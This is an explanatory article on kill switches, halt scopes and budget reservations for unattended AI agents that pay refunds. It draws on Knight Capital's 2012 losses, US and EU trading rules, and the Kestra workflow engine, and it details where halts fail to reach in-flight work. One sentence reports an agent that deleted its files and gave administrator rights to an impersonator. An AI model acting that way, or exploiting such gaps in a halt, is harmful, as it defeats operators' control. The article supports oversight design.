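# Kill switches and budget reservations for unattended AI agent workflows

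## What an unattended agent workflow contains, and what a stop or a budget has to reach

An unattended workflow is a business process that an AI agent carries out without a person watching each step. Companies use them to answer support tickets, correct payroll entries, pay invoices and refund purchases. Two controls limit the damage when a workflow goes wrong. A kill switch lets a person or an automatic rule order a halt to a certain kind of work. A budget reservation sets money aside before the agent acts so that no other action can use it, much as a hotel places a hold on a guest's card at check-in.

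Companies already sell agents that process refunds and payments. Amazon Web Services has added refund-processing agents to its customer-service software, as PYMNTS reported in *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Payouts.com offers agents that handle invoices and schedule payouts within spend limits. The company says they request human input only when a decision falls outside set parameters, according to The Paypers' *Payouts.com launches Digital Employee AI*. Some operators don't let the agent release the money. Coupa, which sells purchasing software, said that one agent prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks of production. A person or a separate system still has to approve the release of that money, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*. If a separate system gives the approval, there may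 be no person watching.

### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only writes text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the harness, the program around the model that turns this text into actions. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out whatever the reply calls for, such as looking up an order, and sends the result back. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the work is finished, someone presses Stop, or the loop reaches a limit on steps or spending.

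In *The Law of Stop* (2026), law professor Perez points out that a model asked to send an e-mail only emits a request, and the program that holds the e-mail account sends the e-mail. That program is conventional software, so an operator can stop it by revoking a credential (a password or digital key), closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes next. The place to enforce a halt is therefore in the programs around the model, ideally just before an effect, which is a change outside the agent's own program, such as a payment or a sent e-mail. But a single piece of work passes through several such programs, and at any moment it may be in one that the operator has not thought of.

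### The places where one refund can sit

A hypothetical company runs two workflows, refunds and supplier invoices, for three online shops. Each shop is a tenant, meaning a customer organisation that shares the system with others. A shopper returns a pair of boots to the shoe shop, which now owes her $120.

The shop waits two days after the warehouse scans a parcel before it starts the refund, so on Tuesday the system holds only a timer set for Thursday. If an operator shuts down every running agent on Wednesday, the timer remains. To stop the refund at this stage, the operator has to disable the timer or make the program it triggers check for a halt when it fires. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, note that a scheduled trigger can still cause an effect when every process in a system is idle.

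On Thursday the timer fires and adds a job, one unit of work, to a queue, which is a stored list of jobs. Programs called workers take jobs from the queue and run them. Work is easiest to stop while it is still in the queue, because no agent has started and the operator can mark the job as cancelled or tell the workers to stop taking jobs.

A moment later a worker has taken the job and holds it in memory, perhaps behind another unfinished job. Ordering the queue to stop handing out jobs can no longer stop the boots job, because the queue has already handed it out. Just before the job starts or an effect happens, the worker itself has to check whether the work is still allowed. This is called an admission check.

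The agent then reads the order, compares it with the return policy and drafts a message to the shopper. To stop it cleanly, the harness must check for a halt between steps. *Nexus* (2026), a paper on running agents across cloud servers and devices, tested the effect of such a check. Its experiment used a task of twelve stages, each of which waited 200 milliseconds and wrote a record, and requested cancellation after the third record. All the tasks that checked for cancellation before writing stopped there, while all those without the check completed the twelve stages, eight or nine of them after the system had answered the cancellation request. The two versions of the task differed only in the check, so the check caused the difference. The experiment covered 24 runs and its effects were local records, so it gives no failure rate for real payments.

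Suppose the agent decides to pay the refund for the boots, but the payment service replies that it is overloaded. The worker stores a retry record ("try again in ten minutes") and moves on to other work. For those ten minutes no program is working on the refund, so a list of active agents would not show it. To stop the refund, the operator has to delete the retry record or rely on another admission check when the wait ends.

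After ten minutes the worker sends the request again, and no answer comes back. The refund is now in-flight work, meaning that it has started and its outcome is unknown. The company's own programs no longer control it. Only the payment service can still refuse it, if it offers a way to do so. Otherwise, the operator has to find out what happened. Sending the request a third time could pay the shopper twice unless the request carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.

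Finally the payment goes through. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, uses the term commit point for the moment after which the program that caused an effect can no longer withdraw it on its own, as when an e-mail has gone out for delivery. A halt after that point cannot undo the effect. If the refund was a mistake, the shop can ask the shopper for the money back or charge her again with her consent. Either step is compensation, a new action that makes up for the old one and may itself fail. Khan separates effects that an operator can compensate for from irreversible ones. A message that discloses a customer's address to a stranger is irreversible. A halt on all payments also blocks the correcting payment, unless the operator makes an exception for it.

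An operator who stops a workflow can see the usual signs of success while some of its effects are still pending. Zhu and Wang describe a case in which a controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the credential that started the work and sees the local process exit. But a queue had already accepted a message, and a worker elsewhere can still turn that message into an effect, such as a refund. Their remedy is a fence, a barrier at the place that accepts the effect, which rejects anything sent under the withdrawn permission. In their tests, an already scheduled effect got through in two runs that used only cancellation and in one that withdrew the permission centrally without a fence. The fence blocked it in the runs that used one, including one after a restart. There were only a handful of runs and no outside provider was involved, so the tests only demonstrate the mechanism.

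Zhu and Wang's protocol reports that the work has stopped, that it has not, or that the result is indeterminate. It never counts an indeterminate result as a stop, even after a timeout. In the boots example, a request without an answer stays "unknown" until the payment service confirms the outcome.

### Five ways to stop work

People use "stop" for several different orders. The table applies each of them to the boots.

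| Order | Effect on the refund | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new work | The timer fires, but no new job enters the queue | Jobs already in the queue or running |
| Pause | The job stays in the queue and no worker takes it | Running jobs; the paused job resumes later |
| Cancel | A waiting job is gone; a running one receives a request to stop and clean up | Code that never checks for the request |
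| Terminate | The worker's process ends at once, without its cooperation | Timers, retry records and requests already sent |
| Revoke credentials | The payment service rejects the agent's next request | The running agent; requests the service has already accepted |

Pausing a queue and cancelling a job have different effects in Roost, a job queue, according to its documentation. When an operator pauses a queue, workers fetch no more jobs from it, but jobs in flight finish normally. Cancelling a job that is waiting, or waiting to be retried, moves it straight to the cancelled state. If the job is already executing, Roost records the cancellation request and notifies the workers, and the worker running the job then cancels the task.

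Frameworks for building agents have similar limits. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing errors that spread between agents, compares several frameworks and finds that stopping work under way mostly depends on that work cooperating, and that the only way to force a stop is to kill a process. In Microsoft's AutoGen, for example, cancelling a run kills the programs that execute code, but tools that the framework cannot interrupt run to completion.

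Termination is usually the second resort because it can lose information. A troubleshooting post on the site of ServiceNow, whose software runs companies' support desks, recommends first trying the Cancel option on the agent's workflow, which needs no administrator rights. If the agent stays stuck, an administrator can end the underlying transaction directly. A worker killed between sending the $120 and recording the answer leaves the company unable to tell from its own records whether the shopper has her money.

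Revoking credentials leaves the agent running but takes away its access. Perez distinguishes a hard stop, which revokes a system's identity and authorisations, from a soft stop, which narrows its permissions or the tools it can reach. A soft stop would let the refund agent keep reading orders and answering shoppers but stop it from paying anyone. Both kinds need preparation, because if all the agents share one key to the payment service, revoking it stops every refund and every invoice for all three shops. Security specialists interviewed for IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommend giving each agent its own identity, separate from that of the person who launched it, and issuing credentials that expire. Access then ends even if nobody notices a problem. Zhu and Wang add that revocation does not reach other credentials derived from the first, copies of the permission stored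 by a service, or work that a provider has already accepted.

### Scope

A halt also needs a scope, the set of work it covers. The run scope covers one execution of a workflow, such as the refund for the boots. The workflow scope covers all refunds, whichever shop they belong to. The tenant scope covers everything the company does for the shoe shop, including invoices. The fleet scope covers all the company's agents and workflows.

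These scopes can overlap without one containing the other. The boots refund belongs to both the refund workflow and the shoe shop, so a halt on either must stop it. A job must not continue if any halt covering it is active, so the worker checks for active halts on the run, the workflow, the tenant and the fleet before starting the job and again before paying.

The rule matters most when people lift halts. Suppose the operator halts all refunds at 10:00 because of a faulty return policy, then halts the shoe shop at 10:05 because someone has stolen its login. At 11:00 a colleague fixes the policy and lifts the refund halt. Refunds resume for the other two shops but not for the boots, because the shoe shop is still halted. If the system stored only a single on/off mark on each job, lifting the refund halt would also erase the halt on the shoe shop.

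The check can also miss a halt that arrives just after it. If a worker checks at 10:04:59 and sends the payment two seconds later, the halt on the shoe shop falls in between and the payment still goes out. Repeating the check closer to the payment narrows the gap but doesn't close it. To close it, the system has to put halts and payments in a single order at the point where it lets payments through, so that each payment comes either before or after the halt. Zhu and Wang require their fences to do this.

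Vendors divide the scopes somewhat differently. Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, can halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A narrow scope avoids stopping healthy agents along with the faulty one. MuleSoft says that on most platforms the only way to stop an agent is to shut down the shared environment it runs in, which also takes every healthy agent there offline. MuleSoft sells an alternative, so its claim about "most platforms" deserves some caution. In the example, though, halting the whole fleet over one bad refund rule would leave three shops' suppliers unpaid.

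Someone must also decide who may use each scope. The shoe shop's manager might reasonably be allowed to halt the shop's work but nobody else's. A stop order therefore needs proof of who sent it. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

### Measuring, capping and reserving money

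A halt depends on a person or a rule detecting trouble, and a budget limits the loss in the meantime. The fees for running the model and the money the agent moves, such as the $120, each need a budget. A refund agent can cost a few cents in fees and give away thousands of dollars, so a limit on one does little to limit the other.

Measuring means adding up what the agents have spent. It doesn't prevent overspending by itself, and it is easy to get wrong when failed requests are retried, so one of Joshi's rules is that a harness must count each billed request exactly once. Capping means refusing an action that would break a limit. A cap on a total can still fail when several workers act at once. Suppose the shoe shop allows $1,000 of refunds a day and has paid out $900. Two workers can read that total at the same time and each send a $90 refund, since either one fits within the remaining $100,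 and together they bring the day's total to $1,080.

Reservations prevent this. The first worker sets aside its $90 before it sends anything, so the second finds $10 available and stops. Once the actual cost is known, the system settles the reservation by replacing the reserved amount with the real one and returning any remainder to the budget. If the action never happened, the system releases the whole amount. Budgets have scopes, as halts do, so a refund may have to fit within limits for the run, the shop and the fleet.

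Developers often start with a per-action cap, which limits the size of each individual action. In a Shopify forum post, *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a developer planned to let an agent pay refunds without approval as long as each stayed within $200 and the value of the order. The agent could pay fifty refunds of $190 in an afternoon without exceeding that cap, and the shop would lose $9,500. The developer also planned an automatic pause after a streak of errors, but successful payments would not trigger it. The cap also does not limit the total when an agent splits one intended refund, the parent action, into several smaller payments that each fit under it.

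When a halt stops a refund, whether the system can release the reserved money depends on whether the payment request has been sent. If the halt comes after the system reserves $120 for the boots refund but before it sends the request, it can release the money immediately. If the request has been sent but has no answer yet, the reservation has to stay in place until the payment service reports the outcome. Releasing it early would let another refund spend money that the first may already have taken.

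## Knight Capital's 2012 losses and the trading rules on kill switches

On 1 August 2012, trading software at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, made unintended trades for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Although the software was conventional and not an AI agent, the case shows how a program can turn a few legitimate instructions into millions of actions before staff can find the fault. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) documented the case in detail in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and no court has tested them.

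### How 212 orders became four million trades

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It used a program called SMARS to send many of its orders to exchanges and other trading venues. SMARS received parent orders from elsewhere in the firm. If no single venue had enough shares on offer, SMARS could split a parent order into several child orders, so a customer's order for 1,000 shares might go out as ten orders for 100 each. For an agent, the parent order corresponds to the parent action and the child orders to its smaller parts.

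A system that splits a parent order into child orders must count the shares filled so that it stops when the parent order is complete. Power Peg, an old feature of SMARS, originally did this. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the SMARS code and did not retest Power Peg. If reactivated after that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely, even after the parent order was filled.

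Nobody did so for seven years. Then Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, due to start on 1 August 2012. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes/no setting, that had once activated the old feature. Setting the flag to "yes" ran the new code on updated servers, but started Power Peg on any server that still had the old code. Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician reviewed the work, and no written procedure required a review.

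On the morning of 1 August, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. In the 1,000-share example, ten child orders would fill the customer's order, but the server would then send thousands more. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

SMARS sent millions of child orders from 212 parent orders. These led to more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. This averaged roughly 19,000 trades per parent order and 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74, where it had sold shares it did not own. Other investors were also affected, as the price of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10 percent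 while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in them.

A per-action cap would probably have let nearly all of this through, since the average trade was for only about 100 shares.

### The unread warnings and the failed repair

The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when some customers' orders for early trading caused an internal system to start sending automatic e-mails to a group of employees. The e-mails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", and the system had sent 97 of them by 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, its staff generally did not read them, and nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the market opened. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses if it had monitored these messages.

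At the market opening, senior employees noticed a large volume of positions building up in an account where Knight temporarily held, among other things, trades that its systems could not match to any unfilled order. The account had a limit of $2 million. If the unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they passed that amount within the first second. But Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block an order. The monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. Because the account collected positions from several sources, the staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones came from.

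The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. The previous version contained the fault, so going back to it, a common response when software fails after an update, spread the problem to those servers. Orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", and without the new code the flag started Power Peg.

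Such a repair only works if the diagnosis is right, whereas disconnecting SMARS would have stopped new child orders from all eight servers, whatever the cause. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and the SEC found that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A halt would also have stopped customers' legitimate orders, and SMARS carried 1 percent or more of all trading in US-listed shares. But Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

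Knight had some automatic controls. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they exceeded a profit and loss limit, but that shutdown did not cover SMARS. Other programs checked orders for errors before passing them on, but the 212 parent orders were small and legitimate, so a check at that stage would have found little wrong. SMARS then multiplied the orders, and Knight had no adequate control on its output. The SEC gave one example of a missing control, a comparison between the orders entering SMARS and those leaving it. An operator of agents has the same reason to put the admission check after the program that splits an action.

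An earlier incident could have led Knight to look for such gaps. In October 2011, one of its desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to produce live price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it did not broadly consider whether it could prevent erroneous orders from its other systems.

### Rule 15c3-5: limits checked before an order leaves

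The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure, Rule 15c3-5 (the market access rule), which it adopted in November 2010. Brokers had to begin complying in July 2011. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. As of July 2026, the rule remains in the eCFR's *Title 17 Commodity and Securities Exchanges*, part of the US government's online code of regulations.

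Rule 15c3-5, *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access*, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system, including those that let customers trade through their connection. These brokers must have controls "reasonably designed" to reject any order that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold. Each customer and the broker itself must have an aggregate threshold, with finer thresholds by sector or security where appropriate. The controls must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates and orders whose price or size looks erroneous, either individually or over a short period.

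SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that "credit" generally refers to customers' trading and "capital" to the broker's trading for its own account. The rule sets no dollar amounts, so each firm chooses its own thresholds and should be prepared to show why it chose them.

The rule requires brokers to count orders towards a customer's threshold when they are entered, rather than when they are executed. While the SEC was drafting the rule, one commenter asked it to count only executed orders. The SEC refused in its adopting release, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), because a fast system can build up a large exposure before the first trades are reported back. Suppose a customer has a threshold of $1 million and sends ten orders of $150,000 within a second. If the broker counts only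 executions and none have been reported yet, the total is still zero and all ten orders pass. If it counts orders entered, the first six take up $900,000 and the broker rejects the seventh. An entered order therefore works much like a budget reservation. Knight's limits for its trading groups left out orders that were still outstanding.

The SEC allowed one exception for trading strategies that enter many orders and complete few. A broker may count an open order at less than its full value if a reasonable model of past behaviour supports the discount, but must keep checking that the model is accurate. This lets a customer trade more under the same threshold, but the total can exceed the threshold if an unusually large number of orders execute at once. An operator that reserves the likely cost of an agent's action, instead of the highest possible cost, accepts the same risk.

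The adopting release also describes a simple way to enforce one limit in several places. A broker with a $1 million limit for a customer who trades at five venues may set a fixed limit of $200,000 at each. The five checks can then never allow more than $1 million in total, and they don't need to communicate. But part of the $1 million can go unused, because the broker is not allowed to raise the limit at one venue when the customer has spent little at the others. In the earlier example of a shop with $100 left in its daily refund budget, giving two workers $50 each would prevent overspending but would also block a $90 refund that a reservation from the shared budget would allow.

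Brokers still struggle to add up exposure across separate systems. The SEC staff wrote in 2014 that a firm using several stand-alone control systems would have to coordinate them. *Market Access Rule*, a page of guidance from FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, reports that some firms rely too heavily on stand-alone systems and do not consider their controls together. FINRA also found firms without adequate procedures to ensure that temporary limit increases end on time. When a firm splits an order into smaller "child" orders, FINRA recommends recording a reference price when the first one goes out and measuring the later ones against it, so the firm can see how far they have moved the price together, even if each moves it only slightly.

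The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may use tools from an exchange or an independent supplier, but customers may not adjust their own credit limits. The equivalent for an unattended workflow is a budget that the agent cannot raise.

Rule 15c3-5 requires thresholds that limit the orders a firm can send, but it does not mention a kill switch or the cancellation of orders already sent. A firm could meet the threshold requirement with no quick way to withdraw orders still waiting at an exchange.

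### Article 12: cancelling orders already sent

European law covers that second task. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as Regulatory Technical Standard 6 (RTS 6), sets organisational requirements for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 12 requires "kill functionality". In the version that Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* lists as applicable since 3 January 2018, a firm must be able to cancel "any or all of its unexecuted orders" immediately in an emergency, at some or all of the trading venues it uses. This covers orders from individual traders, trading desks and, where applicable, clients. The British version, in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, has the same wording.

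The article also requires the firm to be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that information, the firm could cancel all its orders but not pick out the faulty ones. Knight's staff had this difficulty when they looked at an account full of trades from mixed sources.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, was asked whether the law requires a literal kill button. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) says that a firm does not have to join all its trading systems into one piece of software. It may combine switches with written procedures, as long as a single decision can lead to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset of them. Where there is a single button, ESMA suggests gradual procedures, because withdrawing many orders at once can itself disturb a market.

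CQG's *Emergency Controls* describes one way to build a kill switch. CQG, which sells trading software, created a page where users can cancel waiting orders by customer, account, trader, security, algorithm or other criteria. Users can narrow the request further, for example to buy orders only, and must confirm it before any orders are cancelled. The description comes from the vendor and includes no test results.

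Regulators still use Article 12 in supervising automated trading. In February, ESMA (2026) published a briefing for national supervisors that touches on AI in trading. Mondaq's *MiFID Monitor Q1 2026* (2026) reports that the briefing also covers the requirements of RTS 6.

Cancelling orders at Knight would have withdrawn the child orders still waiting at the venues, but it would not have undone completed trades, which eventually numbered more than 4 million, or stopped SMARS from sending new orders. As worded, Article 12 covers only orders that a firm has already submitted. A working halt also has to refuse new orders, which a threshold like those in Rule 15c3-5 does automatically once the total reaches it.

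### How the scopes correspond to those of agents

The two rules divide trading into scopes that resemble those of agent workflows.

| Scope for agents | Rule 15c3-5: what the threshold covers | Article 12: what the firm can cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | A sector or security, where appropriate | Orders from one algorithm, trader or desk |
| Tenant | Each customer | Orders from one client |
| Fleet | The broker itself | All unexecuted orders at all venues |

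The tenant row fits best because a broker's customer, like a software company's customer, shares a system with others and needs its own limits. RTS 6, a European Commission regulation, goes further for clients who trade directly under a firm's trading code. Article 21 requires the firm's systems to be able to monitor those clients' orders and to block or cancel some of them automatically.

The workflow row is a looser match. An algorithm corresponds fairly well to a workflow, but a trading desk may run several algorithms, so it is more like a department with several workflows. A sector threshold applies to what the firm is buying, regardless of which program is buying it. The fleet row is also approximate for Rule 15c3-5, because the staff interprets "capital" as covering the broker's own trading, while separate credit limits cover customers' trading. Article 12 comes closer to a fleet-wide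 stop.

Neither rule specifies a separate limit for each parent order, although Knight's system failed because it lost count at that level. The 212 parent orders came from many customers' legitimate requests, and a count for each one would have stopped the excess at the first unnecessary child order. A firm-wide threshold would have stopped trading later, once Knight had reached the amount it had set. When an agent splits a refund or a purchase into smaller payments, there is the same choice between limiting each original request and limiting the overall total.

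### Where the comparison fails

A trading firm can normally cancel an order on an exchange until it executes. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* also requires trading venues to operate their own kill functionality, which can cancel a member's unexecuted orders at the member's request if the member is technically unable to do so.

A command to cancel all unexecuted orders has a clear meaning at an exchange, but a command to cancel everything an agent has sent may not, because most services that agents act on have no such uniform procedure. An e-mail may leave within a second, with no chance to recall it. A payment service may accept a cancellation for a short time or not at all, and a payroll system may need a correcting entry instead. An operator whose agent uses all of them has to learn a different procedure for each, and some of the agent's actions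 will have no cancel command.

Trading firms can also recover from mistakes more easily. Knight could not withdraw its completed trades, but it could sell the unwanted shares and buy back those it had sold short, which cost it about $460 million. An irreversible effect such as a disclosed address has no dollar value to count against a threshold, so an operator needs to limit the number of messages or block that kind of message.

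Checks before an action transfer from trading to agents more easily than cancellation does. A broker can add up its orders and reject the next one without the exchange's help. An operator can do the same with an agent's payments in its own software, even if the payment service has no cancel command. The operator must still route every payment through that check, including those the agent's tools create by splitting a larger one.

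## How Kestra halts one workflow or one customer

European trading rules require a firm to be able to cancel any subset of its orders in an emergency. Kestra, a workflow engine, offers a comparable choice for business processes. It stores the steps of a process, starts them when they are due and hands them to workers. Kestra added kill switches in its release of 2 March 2026 (*v1.3.0*, 2026). Before that, an administrator had to type commands on the server to make Kestra skip certain work. The switches are in the web interface, but only in the Enterprise and Cloud editions.

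### Four nested scopes

Kestra calls a workflow a flow, a run of it an execution, and each step a task. Flows sit in namespaces, which work like folders and can be nested. According to Kestra's *Immediately Kill, Cancel, or Ignore Executions by Scope*, a kill switch can cover a tenant, a namespace, a flow or an execution.

To halt a namespace, an administrator must also choose its tenant. To halt a flow, they must choose both its tenant and its namespace. Two tenants may each have a flow called "refunds", so the name alone would not identify which one to halt.

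Suppose the company with three online shops gives each shop its own Kestra tenant, with a refund flow and an invoice flow inside. A tenant switch on the shoe shop stops both flows, while a flow switch on its refund flow stops only the refunds. No single switch stops refunds at all three shops, because a flow switch applies to only one tenant. The administrator would have to create three switches and later lift all three.

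The company could instead run one refund flow for everybody and pass in the shop's name with each return. One switch would then halt all refunds, but no scope would cover only the shoe shop's refunds. Kestra doesn't discuss this trade-off, which follows from the way its scopes nest. The way a company first arranges its flows therefore determines which halts it can order quickly.

Kestra also does not say whether a kill switch on a namespace covers the namespaces inside it. Kestra's *Control How Many Flow Executions Run in Parallel* explains that its limits on simultaneous executions do, but an administrator should test whether a kill switch does the same before relying on it.

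### KILL, CANCEL and IGNORE

Each switch has one of three types. The table gives their effects, with inferences marked where Kestra's documentation leaves a gap.

| Type | A new execution | A task already running | The tasks after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KILL | Goes straight to the status KILLED | Runs to completion | Do not run |
| CANCEL | Cannot start | Runs to completion | Do not run, since the execution then ends as CANCELLED (inference) |
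| IGNORE | Kestra ignores its messages | Probably continues (inference) | Probably do not start (inference) |

KILL and CANCEL treat running work almost identically. The main difference is the status they give the execution, which matters because since version 1.3.0 nobody can restart a killed execution or change its status. The release notes give this rule only for killed executions.

Kestra calls IGNORE a last resort for executions that an administrator cannot kill or cancel. The parts of a workflow engine send messages to report events such as a task finishing. If Kestra ignores those messages while a worker is sending the $120 for the boots, the payment probably still goes out, but Kestra may never record it. The shop would then have to ask the payment service what happened.

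Kestra wrote in its launch announcement that KILL "immediately kills running executions and worker tasks", but according to its current documentation, KILL takes effect after the current task completes. An administrator can check which behavior an installation has by enabling the switch on a harmless flow whose only task waits for ten minutes.

The Kill button, which people use on individual executions, is more forceful than the documented switch. Kestra's *Understand Every Execution State from Created to Success* describes an intermediate status, KILLING, during which the system terminates running tasks. By default, Kestra's plugin for killing executions from within a flow also kills any subflows, which are executions that the killed execution started. An administrator could therefore enable a switch to block new refunds and then use the Kill button on those still running. Kestra does not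 document this combination, and terminating a task in the middle of a payment leaves the payment's outcome unknown.

### Executions already waiting when the switch comes on

Kestra can limit how many executions of a flow run at once. Once the limit is reached, further executions wait with the status QUEUED. The documentation on kill switches covers "running" and "new" executions but does not mention queued ones, so it is unclear how a kill switch affects them.

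Suppose the shoe shop's refund flow can run at most five executions at once. Five are running and 40 are waiting when the administrator enables KILL for the flow. The five end after their current tasks and free their places. If Kestra treats the next five as new when they try to start, it kills them too. If the switch doesn't apply to them, they take the freed places and start paying refunds. The second outcome is only a possibility, but a serious one. A test with a few harmless queued executions would show whether it happens.

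Killing a single execution has a similar side effect, even when it works as intended. Killing the boots refund lets the next refund in the queue start. If the fault lies in the return policy, the administrator needs to halt the whole flow.

Kestra also doesn't say what the switch does to executions waiting for a person's approval or a retry, or to tasks that a worker has accepted but not started.

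### When the whole agent is one task

KILL lets the current task finish, so its usefulness depends on how much one task can do. Kestra's AIAgent task type gives a model a goal and a set of tools, which can include web search, other Kestra tasks and whole flows, according to Kestra's *Call LLMs and Run AI Agents Inside Your Flows*. The agent loop runs inside that one task. By default, there is no limit on how many tool calls the agent can make in a row, according to Kestra's *Agent AIAgent*.

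If an operator enables KILL while such a task is running, the documented behaviour implies that the loop runs to its end. For example, if the agent handling the boots is comparing the order with the return policy when the halt arrives, it can still approve the refund, pay the $120 and write to the shopper. Kestra marks the execution KILLED only after that, so the stop looks successful.

The loss grows with the size of the task. If the shop gives one agent task a list of 40 returns worth $120 each, and the operator enables KILL while the agent is paying the third, the agent can still pay the remaining 37, for a total of $4,440.

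Dividing the work into smaller tasks gives the switch places to take effect. The boots refund could be a flow with three tasks:

1. An agent reads the order and the policy and writes down whether to pay and how much. It has no payment tool.
2. An ordinary task sends the payment.
3. Another task writes to the shopper.

A halt during the agent's task now prevents the payment, because Kestra never starts the payment task. If the halt comes during the payment task, the $120 still goes out but the message doesn't, so someone at the shop has to tell the shopper about her refund. With a separate execution for each of the 40 returns, the halt would let through only the payments whose tasks were already running. Separating the tasks doesn't work if the agent keeps a payment tool, since it could then pay before the payment task begins.

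The developer could also make the payment a separate flow that the agent calls as a tool. Each payment would then be a new execution, so a KILL switch on the payment flow should send each new payment straight to KILLED even while the agent's own loop continues. This is an inference from two documented features, and Kestra gives no example of using them together. Unlike the three-task flow, this design lets the agent choose the order of its steps.

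Developers who keep the loop in one task can at least limit the number of successive tool calls. A limit of ten makes the agent stop sooner after a halt, but all ten calls could still be payments.

Switching off the machine that runs the agent may make matters worse. When Kestra loses contact with a worker, it by default waits for a grace period, then gives the worker's unfinished jobs to another worker so that each job runs at least once, according to Kestra's account of server failures. An agent task that had already paid for the boots could therefore restart from the beginning and pay again, unless both payment requests carry the same idempotency key. An administrator can turn off this resubmission, but then tasks interrupted by a real failure stay incomplete.

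### Dates, records and banners

Every kill switch needs a start date, which defaults to the current time. The end date is optional. If the payment service announces repairs from 2:00 to 4:00 on Sunday morning, an administrator can schedule a halt on refunds for those two hours. An end date is riskier during an incident because the halt would expire even if nobody had fixed the fault. A switch without an end date stays on until someone disables it, which may delay legitimate refunds but prevents a faulty agent from restarting overnight.

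Kestra's audit log records each time someone creates, enables, disables or archives a switch. Deleting a switch only archives it, so an investigator can still find it months later. When KILL or CANCEL stops an execution, Kestra labels that execution with the switch responsible. The interface hides such labels by default, and an administrator has to search for them by their exact name and value. Kestra's *How System and Hidden Labels Work for Admin Metadata* does not give this label's name, so it's worth finding out in a test.

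While a switch is on, Kestra shows a banner only to people in the namespace or tenant that the switch covers. The banner includes any reason the administrator adds, such as "return policy under repair". Support staff at the shoe shop who read it would know why a refund is late and would be less likely to pay it by hand and have the agent pay it again later.

The switches are in the console of the instance owner, who runs the whole installation. The shoe shop's manager would apparently have to ask the owner to halt the shop's work, even when the manager notices the problem first.

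### Maintenance Mode as the halt for everything

None of the four scopes covers all tenants. To stop the whole platform, Kestra has Maintenance Mode, which it designed for upgrades and migrations. Kestra's *Pause New Executions Safely During System Upgrades* describes the effects in more detail than the kill-switch page. In this mode, Kestra holds requests to create or restart executions. Running executions do not move to their next task, and workers finish their current work but start nothing new. Scheduled triggers stop, and the timers for retries and pauses wait. In the boots example, both the timer set for Thursday and the retry after ten minutes would wait.

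Like KILL, Maintenance Mode can leave a long agent task running, because workers finish their current tasks. It also stops healthy work at every shop. When the administrator leaves Maintenance Mode, everything resumes, including a refund flow with a faulty policy, so the administrator needs to repair or disable that flow first.

Kestra's pages differ on whether running executions continue in Maintenance Mode. According to *Monitor Services, Handle Upgrades, and Manage Global Settings*, the overview of the owner's console, they may finish before the services stop, but according to the page on Maintenance Mode, they do not advance. If a $120 refund's next task is the payment, the money could still go out under the first description but not the second.

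### A table of active halts

Kestra does not publish how it looks up kill switches when an execution starts, so the design below is an inference about how an operator could build such a check using Kestra's scopes. It stores each halt as a separate table row instead of marking the jobs.

| Halt | Covers | Starts | Ends | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shoe shop, refund flow | 10:00 | Open | Faulty return policy |
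| 2 | Toy shop, refund flow | 10:00 | Open | Faulty return policy |
| 3 | Bookshop, refund flow | 10:00 | Open | Faulty return policy |
| 4 | Shoe shop, everything | 10:05 | Open | Stolen login |

When a job is about to start, the worker follows these steps:

1. Read the job's tenant, namespace, flow and execution number. If the namespace lies inside others, add those too.
2. Find every row that covers any of these and is in force now, along with any halt on the whole fleet.
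3. If there are no such rows, start the job.
4. If there are any, do not start it. Note all the matching halts on the job's record, then hold the job or cancel it as the halts specify. If they disagree, hold it, because the operator can still cancel a held job later.
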